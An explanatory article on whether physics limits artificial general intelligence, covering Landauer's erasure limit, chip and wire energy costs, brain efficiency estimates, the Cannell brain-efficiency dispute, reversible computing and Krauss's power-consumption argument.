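# Physical limits on building intelligent machines

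## What it means to say that physics limits intelligence

A computer is a physical object. Every operation happens somewhere in a chip, takes some time and turns some energy into heat, and somebody has to make the chip, power it and cool it. A brain's operations also take space, time and energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer stated the general principle that information always has a physical carrier, so what anyone can do with it depends, as Landauer wrote, on the laws of physics and on "the parts available in the universe". His obituary in Nature, *Head and heart of the physics of information* (1999), lists strands of DNA, neurons and transistors among the carriers.

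Hardly anyone denies that physics limits intelligence, but people disagree about what this implies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area, and for superintelligence, a machine well beyond that. Some researchers think that people who forecast such machines forget that computing is physical, and treat intelligence as an abstract quantity that can grow without regard to energy, heat, distance or materials. Tim Dettmers (2025) makes this criticism most forcefully in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods of running AI models on less hardware. Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, disagrees, and Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. The two discuss their views together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

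The debate is older than that. In a short essay, *What, Me Worry?*, the theoretical physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) argued that thinking computers were far off because they would draw so much power. Anders Sandberg, who had earlier collected estimates of the brain's computing capacity, replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan (2023) took a position closer to Krauss's in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. The research organisation Forethought takes the possibility of very rapid AI progress seriously, and published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the challenges it would bring.

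### The basic quantities

A bit is a choice between two states, such as 0 and 1. Chips handle bits with transistors, which are very small electrical switches. Some transistor circuits do arithmetic, and others store bits in memory until the arithmetic circuits use them.

Most of what an AI system does is arithmetic, so people count its work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift a small apple by a metre. A watt is one joule per second. Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its watts gives its energy efficiency in FLOP per joule. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote their paper, performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 million watts, or about 80 billion FLOP per joule.

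In present-day AI, a model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. Running the model means carrying out that sequence, and training it means finding parameters that make the outputs good. Training uses resources before anyone can use the model, and running it uses more with every use. An argument about the power a machine draws while it thinks concerns only running, and does not address the resources needed to produce the machine.

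Nearly all training today relies on gradients. The training program feeds the model an example, measures the error in the output, and calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

Evolution works by variation and selection. Copies differ from their parents at random, and those that do better leave more copies. Each trial yields only a result for the whole organism, without a slope to show which changes would improve it, and most random changes do not help. Gradient-based methods usually need far fewer trials where both approaches apply, but they require a measurable error that changes smoothly with the parameters. Selection requires only that some variants outlast others.

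The brain has its own parts. A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals, and a human brain has about 100 billion of them. The signal a neuron sends is a spike, a brief electrical pulse. It passes to other neurons across junctions called synapses, of which there are somewhere between 100 trillion and a thousand trillion. Sandberg relays a neat piece of bookkeeping by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Take 100 billion neurons that each spike about once a second, at 10⁻¹⁰ joules a spike: that makes 10 watts. Take 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on one signal a second, at 10⁻¹⁴ joules a signal: another 10 watts. The total is 20 watts, the usual figure for the brain's consumption. (Stiefel and Coggan use 12 watts and Krauss 10. A factor of two makes no difference to anything that follows.)

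### Physical, technology and supply limits

The word "limit" covers at least three different things in this debate, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A physical limit holds whatever technology is used. *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (Landauer, 1961) gives the best-known example. A machine that erases information must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit at room temperature. The speed of light sets another limit, since no signal can travel more than about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, however good the wire.

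A technology limit applies to one way of building machines. Stiefel and Coggan believe that nobody can build a superintelligence with present-day semiconductors, but they do not think it is impossible in principle. Even if they are right, a different kind of hardware could still avoid this limit.

A supply limit is a bound on how much people can build or power by a given date. It needs a date because the supply changes. Stiefel and Coggan put US generating capacity in February 2022 at about 1.2 × 10¹² watts. The country could not have powered a machine that needed twice as much at that time, though no law of nature ruled out such a machine. The "energy scarcity" that Quartz describes as a growing concern among companies pursuing superintelligence is also a supply limit.

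It matters which kind of limit an argument establishes, because an invention can overcome a technology limit, and money and time can overcome a supply limit, but nothing can overcome a physical limit. Dettmers writes that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and that if our brains were any larger, her gut could not extract enough nutrients to keep both alive. He calls the resulting ceiling on human intelligence a physical boundary. Even if the physiology is correct, that boundary applies to animals that get their energy by digesting food, not to machines that run on electricity. In the terms used here, it is a technology limit, with primate biology as the technology. Dettmers also says that digital computing is close to the same limits, but that claim needs a separate argument about chips.

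### The four steps of a limiting argument

Anyone who wants to get from "computation is physical" to "this machine cannot exist" has to establish four things:

1. The bound: some resource (power, space, time, material) is available only up to a certain amount.
2. The need: intelligence of the level in question takes a certain amount of that resource.
3. The comparison: the need is greater than the bound.
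4. No way around: no cheaper method, substitute or slower pace would do.

A toy case shows how these work. Suppose someone claims that a machine of human ability could not run on the power of one large supercomputer. For the bound, take Frontier's 21 million watts. For the need, take published estimates of how many operations a brain performs in a second, and treat each operation as one FLOP. Sandberg's post contains a wide spread of such estimates. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, reasoned from the energy cost of nerve signals in 1989 and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. The research group AI Impacts collected several estimates with a median of 10¹⁸. Sandberg himself once used figures up to 10²⁵, to be on the safe side. At Frontier's efficiency the comparison then comes out like this:

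| Assumed need (FLOP/s) | Power required | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ (Merkle, low) | 125 watts | a little less than a laptop processor, at 150 watts |
| 10¹⁶ (Merkle, high) | 125 thousand watts | under 1% of Frontier |
| 10¹⁸ (AI Impacts, median) | 12.5 million watts | a bit more than half of Frontier |
| 10²⁵ (Sandberg, high) | 125 trillion watts | about 100 times US generating capacity in 2022 |

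The claim is badly wrong on the table's first line and holds by a factor of about six million on the last. The bound comes from a specification sheet and the comparison is simple division, so nearly all the doubt is in the estimated need, which ranges over twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion). Sandberg himself says that assuming a number of operations and then computing the energy required "will give you any answer you want". He also warns that the estimates do not all count the same thing, so the table is rougher than it looks.

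The estimates vary this widely because nobody knows which processes in the brain matter for thinking. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only if it carries out computation of the same order of complexity, and they rule out clever programs as a shortcut. Sandberg thinks it is a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. Steven Byrnes's estimate, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is near the bottom of the range. He concludes that one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip, of the type that also runs most AI) would probably be plenty for a machine that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He finds estimates of memory similarly uncertain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he estimates that it has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

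The claim that the limit cannot be avoided also deserves some suspicion. Chips have become more efficient. The GPUs in Sandberg's post used about a billionth of a joule per FLOP, and Frontier uses about an eightieth of that. A machine can also run slowly. If it needs ten times the available power to think at human speed, it can think at a tenth of that speed on the power it has, provided its hardware uses less power when it computes more slowly. Slowness would be a real handicap, but the original claim was that the machine could not exist.

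Still, eighty is far smaller than 10¹². Until someone narrows the estimate of what intelligence requires, most arguments of this form will reflect the writer's view of the brain more than they reflect physics.

### What the brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and does everything we call human thought, so no law of nature forbids human-level intelligence in an object of that size and power. If someone calculates that physics rules out a human-level mind on less than a billion watts, the calculation must contain a mistake, even if no one has found it yet. Krauss has doubts about the near term but accepts the point in substance. Apart from practical obstacles, he can imagine "no other impediment in principle" to a self-aware machine.

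Thinking does not necessarily require as much energy as the brain uses, though. Sandberg calls the brain "merely a proof of existence", since other systems might do the same mental work with far less energy or far more. He gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a moment, because the person has to use general-purpose machinery that works on a timescale of seconds. Cells also have to grow and maintain themselves from the inside, which chips don't have to do. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* considers the opposite possibility, that brains are already highly efficient. In that case, he thinks, AGI would use computation and data in predictably brain-like ways and would resemble a human mind more than most people expect.

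The brain also doesn't show that silicon can do what neurons do. Dettmers made this point in an online comment, as tim_dettmers, arguing that the brain packs its computing far more densely than any classical computer we will ever be able to design, and that a silicon copy of such a structure would overheat. He may well be right about the density, but a machine doesn't have to be as small as a brain. A data centre can spread the same work over a large building if sending signals across it doesn't take too much energy or time. The brain's existence doesn't show whether this is achievable. A single counterexample refutes a claimed physical limit, so the brain is strong evidence against claims that physics forbids human-level minds, but it doesn't rule out limits set by technology or supply.

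The brain is also weak evidence about how fast intelligent machines could be built. Each brain takes about two decades to grow and learn, and its design took far longer to evolve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives a similar warning about fruit flies. Their populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply that fast, but not whether machines and factories could.

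A single human brain is no direct evidence about whether physics permits minds above the human level, but humanity as a whole is a little evidence. Its eight billion brains use about 160 billion watts, roughly an eighth of American generating capacity in 2022, and together they do things that no single person could. So physics permits a system that outperforms any individual, at least when the system is a society. We have no example to show whether it permits a single mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

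### Cognitive work and physical work

"Human-level" can describe a machine that can do all cognitive tasks, the sort a person could do at a desk, or one that can also do physical work such as nursing, plumbing, sewing, or repairing a roof.

Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work. In IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and add that researchers have not agreed on what exactly would qualify. On one scale of AGI levels, described in doc.surf's *artificial general intelligence*, a system is "competent" when it outperforms half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dettmers objects that a machine that can do everything a human can do must be able to do physical work, since physical work makes up the largest sector of the economy.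 He argues that a definition without it holds forecasters to too low a standard.

People can define AGI as they like, but the definition determines which arguments are relevant. The energy used per FLOP matters under both the narrower and the wider definition, while the difficulty of teaching a robot to handle cloth matters only under the wider one. If robots stayed clumsy for fifty years while software came to match the best human experts in law, mathematics and engineering, Dettmers's title would be true by his own definition, but most people who use the term AGI would say that AGI had arrived.

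A machine that met only the narrower target could still affect the physical world by designing equipment and by directing people and existing machines. How quickly it could do so depends partly on what it was trying to build. Epoch AI criticizes forecasters for thinking hard about how good AI systems might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests first fixing the assumptions about ability, for example a billion systems that each match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then working out how long those systems would need to produce a specific technology.

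## The least energy that computing and signalling require

The minimum heat that Landauer calculated applies only to erasing information. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for storing or moving a bit. Real machines use far more energy than Landauer's minimum on all three operations, and people disagree about how much of that excess engineers can ever remove.

### Why erasing a bit produces heat

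Imagine a memory that stores one bit as the position of a tiny particle. The particle can rest in either of two hollows with a ridge between them. The left hollow stands for 0 and the right hollow for 1. Molecules of the surrounding water, at temperature T, keep knocking the particle about, but the ridge is high enough to keep it where it is. To erase the bit, someone carries out a procedure that leaves the particle in the left hollow wherever it was before. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the heat this must produce:

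1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either hollow. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Afterwards only one state is possible. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the memory and its surroundings together cannot fall on average. The entropy of the water must therefore rise by at least k ln 2.
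4. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb an amount of heat Q gain entropy Q/T. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit of memory at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the memory is made of. This minimum is called the Landauer limit.

Ordinary logic circuits erase information all the time. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs a 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the circuit keeps no record of which.

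An erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum. If it succeeds with probability p, the least heat is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)]. At p = 1 this is the full limit, at 0.95 it is about 70% of it, and at one half, where the procedure achieves nothing, it is zero. (This formula becomes important in the dispute about the brain below.)

Bérut and colleagues built the two-hollow memory in Lyon, using a silica bead two micrometres across in water. A laser beam jumped ten thousand times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, making a hollow at each. At high laser power, the ridge between the hollows was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge to about 2.2 kT by turning the laser down over one second. They then moved the whole water cell so that the flow pushed the bead to the left,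 and restored the ridge. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second. They calculated the heat from the pushing force and the bead's movement, and averaged it over a few hundred runs at each setting. With slower erasures, the average heat fell and levelled off at kT ln 2.

In the experiment, the bead finished in the correct hollow in at most about 95% of runs, because it could still escape while the ridge was rising. The experimenters also did not measure the heat from moving the ridge, though simulations suggested that it was only about a tenth of the limit. Other groups have since tested different kinds of memory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) found that the heat from erasing tiny magnets agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019)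 lists a further test on a single atom.

### What speed and reliability add

The erasures in Lyon took seconds, while a transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Faster erasure takes more energy because of friction. Water resists the bead with a force proportional to its speed, so moving it the same distance twice as fast produces twice the heat. For a bead of that size, a steady move of one micrometre in one second heats the water by about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, more than six times the Landauer limit. If the move takes ten seconds, the heat is about two thirds of the limit. Electrical resistance likewise produces more heat when the same charge moves through a circuit faster.

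Reliability also raises the minimum energy. Random thermal motion can push a bit over its barrier, and the probability of finding it on the wrong side is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates the right state from the wrong one. At 40 kT, this probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip would make about sixty errors a second at 40 kT, but only one every three months at 60 kT. Because each additional kT cuts the error rate by a factor of 2.7, reliability requires energies of some tens of kT, but not thousands.

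The energy that protects a bit does not have to become heat. It does in ordinary chips, because the circuit discards the old signal's energy whenever a bit changes. A more elaborate circuit could in principle recover most of that energy, and would then have to lose only kT ln 2. How much is lost depends heavily on the procedure. Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, studied erasures whose controls follow the same course forwards and backwards in time. Reliable erasure of this kind dissipates far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and the dissipation grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. Boyd and colleagues recommend procedures without that symmetry.

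Real devices also have sources of noise other than temperature. *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* gives a higher minimum energy for erasing a bit stored as charge on a quantum dot, a speck of semiconductor small enough to hold just a few electrons. The extra terms in this minimum can be larger than the thermal term.

### The cost of charging a wire

A wire inside a chip carries a bit as a voltage, for example 0 volts for a 0 and 0.7 volts for a 1. To raise the voltage, the circuit has to put charge on the wire. The wire's capacitance C is the charge it takes per volt, so a change of V volts needs a charge of CV. The wire's voltage rises from zero to V in proportion to the charge on it, so the charge arrives at an average of V/2 and the wire stores ½CV² of energy. The power supply delivers all the charge at the full voltage, so it provides CV², and the other half becomes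 heat in the wire and the transistor. When the wire returns to zero volts, the stored half also becomes heat. Each change of voltage therefore uses ½CV² on average.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the capacitance of wires on a chip as about 2 picofarads per centimetre, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads per millimetre. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips.) At 0.7 volts, changing the voltage on a millimetre of wire once takes ½ × 2 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.7², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Moving one bit by a millimetre therefore takes about 17 million times the Landauer limit.

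Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy needed to send a signal along each millimetre of wire. According to Ho and colleagues, industry figures for wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals. Better insulation between the wires could reduce the capacitance by a factor of about four at most, because the traditional insulator gives only about four times the capacitance that empty space would. Engineers can also shorten the wires or lower the voltage. The second is very effective because the energy is proportional to the voltage squared. At 0.1 volts, the same millimetre would need a fiftieth as much energy, but transistors work poorly at such voltages. In circuits that other engineers have analysed, the most efficient voltage is about 0.2 volts, because below it the energy lost to leakage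 current grows faster than the savings.

### How far present chips are from the limit

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. If each operation has to erase ten bits, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP, and the chip uses 25 million times as much. Ten is a guess, but even with a hundred erased bits the chip would use 2.5 million times the minimum.

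The H100 dates from 2022. At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best AI chips would be about four times as efficient by 2026. A leading chip would then use about 6 million times the minimum energy under the ten-bit assumption.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the gap chips of the present kind could close. They added up the energy of the transistors that switch during one 4-bit operation and the energy of the wires that connect them, and left out trips to separate memory chips. For each quantity they chose a range that they considered possible for the best chip anyone could build:

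| Quantity | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |

They then drew values from these ranges at random many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy a simple multiplier uses grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to compare this with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, which gave 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so improvements of 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite plausible. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach a 207-fold gain in about sixteen years.

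Such a chip would still use about 100,000 times the Landauer limit for each 16-bit operation, again assuming that each operation erases ten bits. The technology limit would therefore stop progress long before the physical limit did. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* reuses the 200-fold figure and estimates that energy efficiency could improve by about six orders of magnitude in total before reaching the Landauer limit.

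### The brain on the same scale

Comparing the brain with the Landauer limit is harder, because nobody knows how many bits a brain erases. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* makes two attempts, with results about ten orders of magnitude apart. Both also need correcting, because Sandberg takes the limit at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but kT ln 2 at 310 kelvin is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

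Sandberg starts with the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. Under the corrected limit, this allows at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second (he gives 1.6 × 10²²), or about 8 million per synapse per second if there are 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each. He then treats each synapse as a small piece of nerve cell, simulated with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe in detail the electric currents through a cell's membrane. The simulation takes 1.2 million FLOP per second. If each FLOP erases one bit, the synapse uses only 7 times the minimum energy for that computation (Sandberg's figure is 16.6).

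His other estimate starts from the information that a network of neurons loses as it runs. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow until nobody could work out the exact past state from the present one. Fred Wolf and Michael Monteforte calculated that a simple model of neurons loses about one bit per spike. A hundred billion neurons that each spike once a second would lose 10¹¹ bits a second. At the corrected limit, this requires 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain uses 67 billion times as much.

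The two results differ only because the methods count different things as erasures. For every neuron, Sandberg's first method counts 8,000 synapses with 1.2 million operations a second each, or almost 10 billion operations a second in all, while the other method counts one bit. The table adds two intermediate cases. The first uses a simpler neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich, mentioned by Sandberg, that needs 13 FLOP where the detailed equations need 1,200. The second counts signals at synapses, using Meier's figure of 10¹⁵ a second, and allows ten erased bits for each.

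| What counts as erasure | Bits erased per second | Least power at 310 K | The brain's 20 watts exceed it by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bit per FLOP, detailed simulation | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 watts | 7 times |
| One bit per FLOP, Izhikevich's model | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03 watts | 650 times |
| Ten bits per signal at a synapse | 10¹⁶ | 0.00003 watts | 670,000 times |
| One bit per spike | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts | 67 billion times |

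The top line is the least believable. If each FLOP of the detailed simulation erased ten bits instead of one, the minimum would be 28 watts, which is more than the brain uses. The brain cannot break the second law, so such a simulation must erase more bits than the brain does, because it has to do arithmetic to reproduce currents that simply flow in a cell. The bottom line probably underestimates the brain's erasure, because it comes from a very simple model in which a neuron does little except spike. The true figure is likely to be somewhere between the two, which would put the brain's energy use at least hundreds of times above the Landauer limit, and quite possibly millions of times.

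### Jacob Cannell's case for an efficient brain

These minimum figures leave out the energy needed for reliability and for wires. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell adds both and concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the energy limit for a machine of its size. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had put the brain about a factor of a million from the limit. Cannell reasons that if Yudkowsky were right, machines that had caught up with the brain could still improve their efficiency by that factor, perhaps quickly, but that they will have little left to gain if the brain is already near the limit.

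Cannell puts the energy of one reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), or 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. He compares a synapse to an analog multiplier, which multiplies by letting varying amounts of charge through. To be accurate to 8 bits, the multiplier needs about 100,000 charge carriers, roughly the number of ions that cross the membrane when a synapse passes on a signal.

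Cannell's treatment of wires became the most disputed part of his analysis. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses one bit's worth of energy to pass the bit to the next. At 1 electronvolt per nanometre, a wire uses roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). This falls to about 10 femtojoules at a tenth of a volt with elaborate error correction. Real wires on chips use about 100, and Cannell took the agreement as strong support for his model.

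In a reply titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a writer who posts as DaemonicSigil argues that the energy representing a bit need not all turn into heat when the bit is erased, so kT ln 2 remains the minimum even for very reliable erasure. Nothing in physics requires the multiplication at synapses to be analog. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has a minimum energy of less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's analog version. Moving information has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy of the launch.

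Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which discard the energy of their signals, and that he understood the potential of other kinds. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" suggests something much stronger, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He kept his position on reliability. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's follow-up post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, he argued that kT ln 2 is only an average over many attempts and does not guarantee that one particular bit is erased, and that raising or lowering an energy barrier is itself a bit operation that uses energy. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves in exactly the same way whatever the bit was, so moving it creates no new information to erase.

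DaemonicSigil's argument is stronger than Cannell's. Cannell writes that the simple limit of kT ln 2 holds only for an erasure that has a 50% chance of success or takes infinitely long. The formula in Bérut and colleagues' paper contradicts the claim about success, because it gives a minimum of zero at 50% and kT ln 2 for an erasure that always works. Cannell is closer to right about time, since only very slow erasures approach the limit.

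Both sides had cited Michael Frank, an engineer who has spent much of his career on reversible computing, and he eventually joined the comments. He explained that the higher energy requirement applies to conventional designs that throw away the signal energy. Better procedures can come closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. His explanation supports DaemonicSigil on the physics and Cannell on the chips that people build.

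### Wires, and the prize

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that the wires in chips use up to a million times more energy than they need to. He credits the main idea to Eli Yablonovitch of Berkeley. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of only about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the thermal noise in a wire. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both because that is simple, and the energy used in a wire grows with the square of the voltage.

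To save that energy, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or replace transistors with switches that work at a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical switches that open and close a physical contact. He thinks at least some of them are sound in principle, but he doesn't particularly expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

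He also rejects the picture of tiles. When a circuit raises the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire over 100 picoseconds, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire, because a signal crosses it in only about a picosecond. So no stretch of wire holds an old bit that the next step has to overwrite. Another commenter traced the tiles to papers by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, who had used them for a processor whose components are as small and densely packed as possible. There the energy goes into copying each switch's output to about four other switches. For long wires, the same literature uses the ordinary capacitance formula, as Byrnes does.

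Cannell's number matched real chips because ½CV² for a millimetre of wire at 1 volt also happens to be 100 femtojoules. The two models differ at lower voltages. At a tenth of a volt, the capacitance formula gives 1 femtojoule, while Cannell's model gives 10.

A commenter called spxtr then gave a counterexample, an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. When 1 watt of signal goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest becomes heat. Standard formulas for noise and capacity give the cable a maximum rate of about 160 billion bits a second, so at that rate the heat is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that spxtr took to be Cannell's lower bound.

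Cannell conceded that "fundamental" had been an unfortunate word. He wrote that he had meant a trade-off between size and energy in very small wires that dissipate their signals, which a thick cable avoids because of its size. He still thinks it significant that nerve fibres and copper wires use similar energy per nanometre, although evolution and engineers produced them separately, from different materials.

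Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a reward in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* because he was impressed by the analysis but could not assess it himself. In the discussion of that post, one commenter asked how a synapse that uses some 10,000 molecules and thousands of ions to pass on a single spike could be near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that the synapse uses them for multiplication, storage and learning. The commenter answered that this did not explain why it needed so many molecules and ions.

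Gietelink Oldenziel announced the winners in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who also co-wrote the CMOS estimate, each received $150, and Cannell paid part of the prize money himself. The prize rewarded new technical arguments, and Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls his own assessment a layman's, did not try to decide who was right. However, he said that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

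Cannell's argument fails as a claim about physical law because the tile model is wrong and neither reliability nor distance requires the energy he attributed to it. His view of ordinary chips holds up much better. Conventional circuits lose about an electronvolt or more per reliable bit operation, and wire capacitance has hardly improved in years. Cannell thinks GPUs are one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, and Ho and colleagues, using a much more careful method, estimated 2.3 orders of magnitude.

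His claim about the brain is the hardest to judge because it depends on how much precision a synapse needs, and energy use rises steeply with precision in analog devices. The brain may well be close to the best that wet cells can do, but that would only be a limit of the technology.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing would not be subject to it. Such a computer has to use gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original three bits.

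A long calculation made of such gates leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy that the design was meant to save. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid erasing them. The machine runs the calculation to the end, copies the answer to a blank part of the memory, and then runs every step of the calculation backwards. This returns the intermediate results to their starting values and leaves only the answer and the input.

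The supply voltage to the wires must similarly rise gradually instead of jumping to its full value. Less energy then turns into heat in the resistance, and the circuit can recover the stored energy when the voltage falls again. For a wire with resistance R and capacitance C, a steady rise over a time t wastes about CV² × RC/t. A rise that takes 100 times RC wastes a fiftieth of the ½CV² lost in a sudden jump. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment that moved charge gradually across a resistor and lost far less than kT ln 2 when the movement erased no information.

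In reversible computing, running the computation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and keeping the intermediate results takes memory. Changing voltages slowly also makes chips slower, so the same work needs more of them. A conventional gate uses some of the energy it dissipates to restore its output to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. A reversible machine doesn't do this, so small errors build up until something corrects them, and correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong. Sandberg adds that new memory has to be set to a known state before use, which is also an erasure. Reversible computing can reduce the number of erasures enormously, but probably not to zero.

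During the dispute, Cannell described the field as roughly Frank and some graduate students. It has grown a little since. In 2025 the London company Vaire Computing, which Frank had joined, produced a first test chip designed to recover part of its switching energy. Such demonstrations are a long way from an AI processor, and Frank himself says much work remains before anyone can call these ideas truly practical. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate, and Forethought says only that these designs could go beyond the six orders of magnitude.

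Even a perfectly reversible computer would face some limits, though they are extremely remote. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. Jacob Bekenstein had earlier shown that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/(2π). For a kilogram of matter in a litre of space, that is about 10⁴² bits. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that an "ultimate laptop" of that size and mass would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits if all its mass were available as energy for computing. Its temperature would be more than half a billion degrees. Frontier, which fills a large room, is about 32 orders of magnitude slower.

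## How much power a human-level machine would need

A machine's power consumption is the energy it uses per operation multiplied by the number of operations it performs per second. An H100 uses 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. Arguments that human-level machines would need too much energy depend on very high estimates of how many operations thinking takes.

### Krauss's 10 terawatts

In 2015, Krauss wrote that a machine with the storage and processing capability of a human mind, built with the computers of the time, would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. A brain needs about 10 watts, so computers were less efficient by a factor of 10¹². Krauss assumed that their efficiency would double every three years, so the 40 doublings needed to match the brain would take about 120 years. He thought that many doublings extremely unlikely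 unless computers came to work in an essentially different way.

He did not explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculated how much computing it implied. The world's computers used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. The only estimate Sandberg found in the same range came from Paul Thagard, who argued in 2002 that the brain has far more computing elements than neurons, and that these elements might even be single protein molecules.

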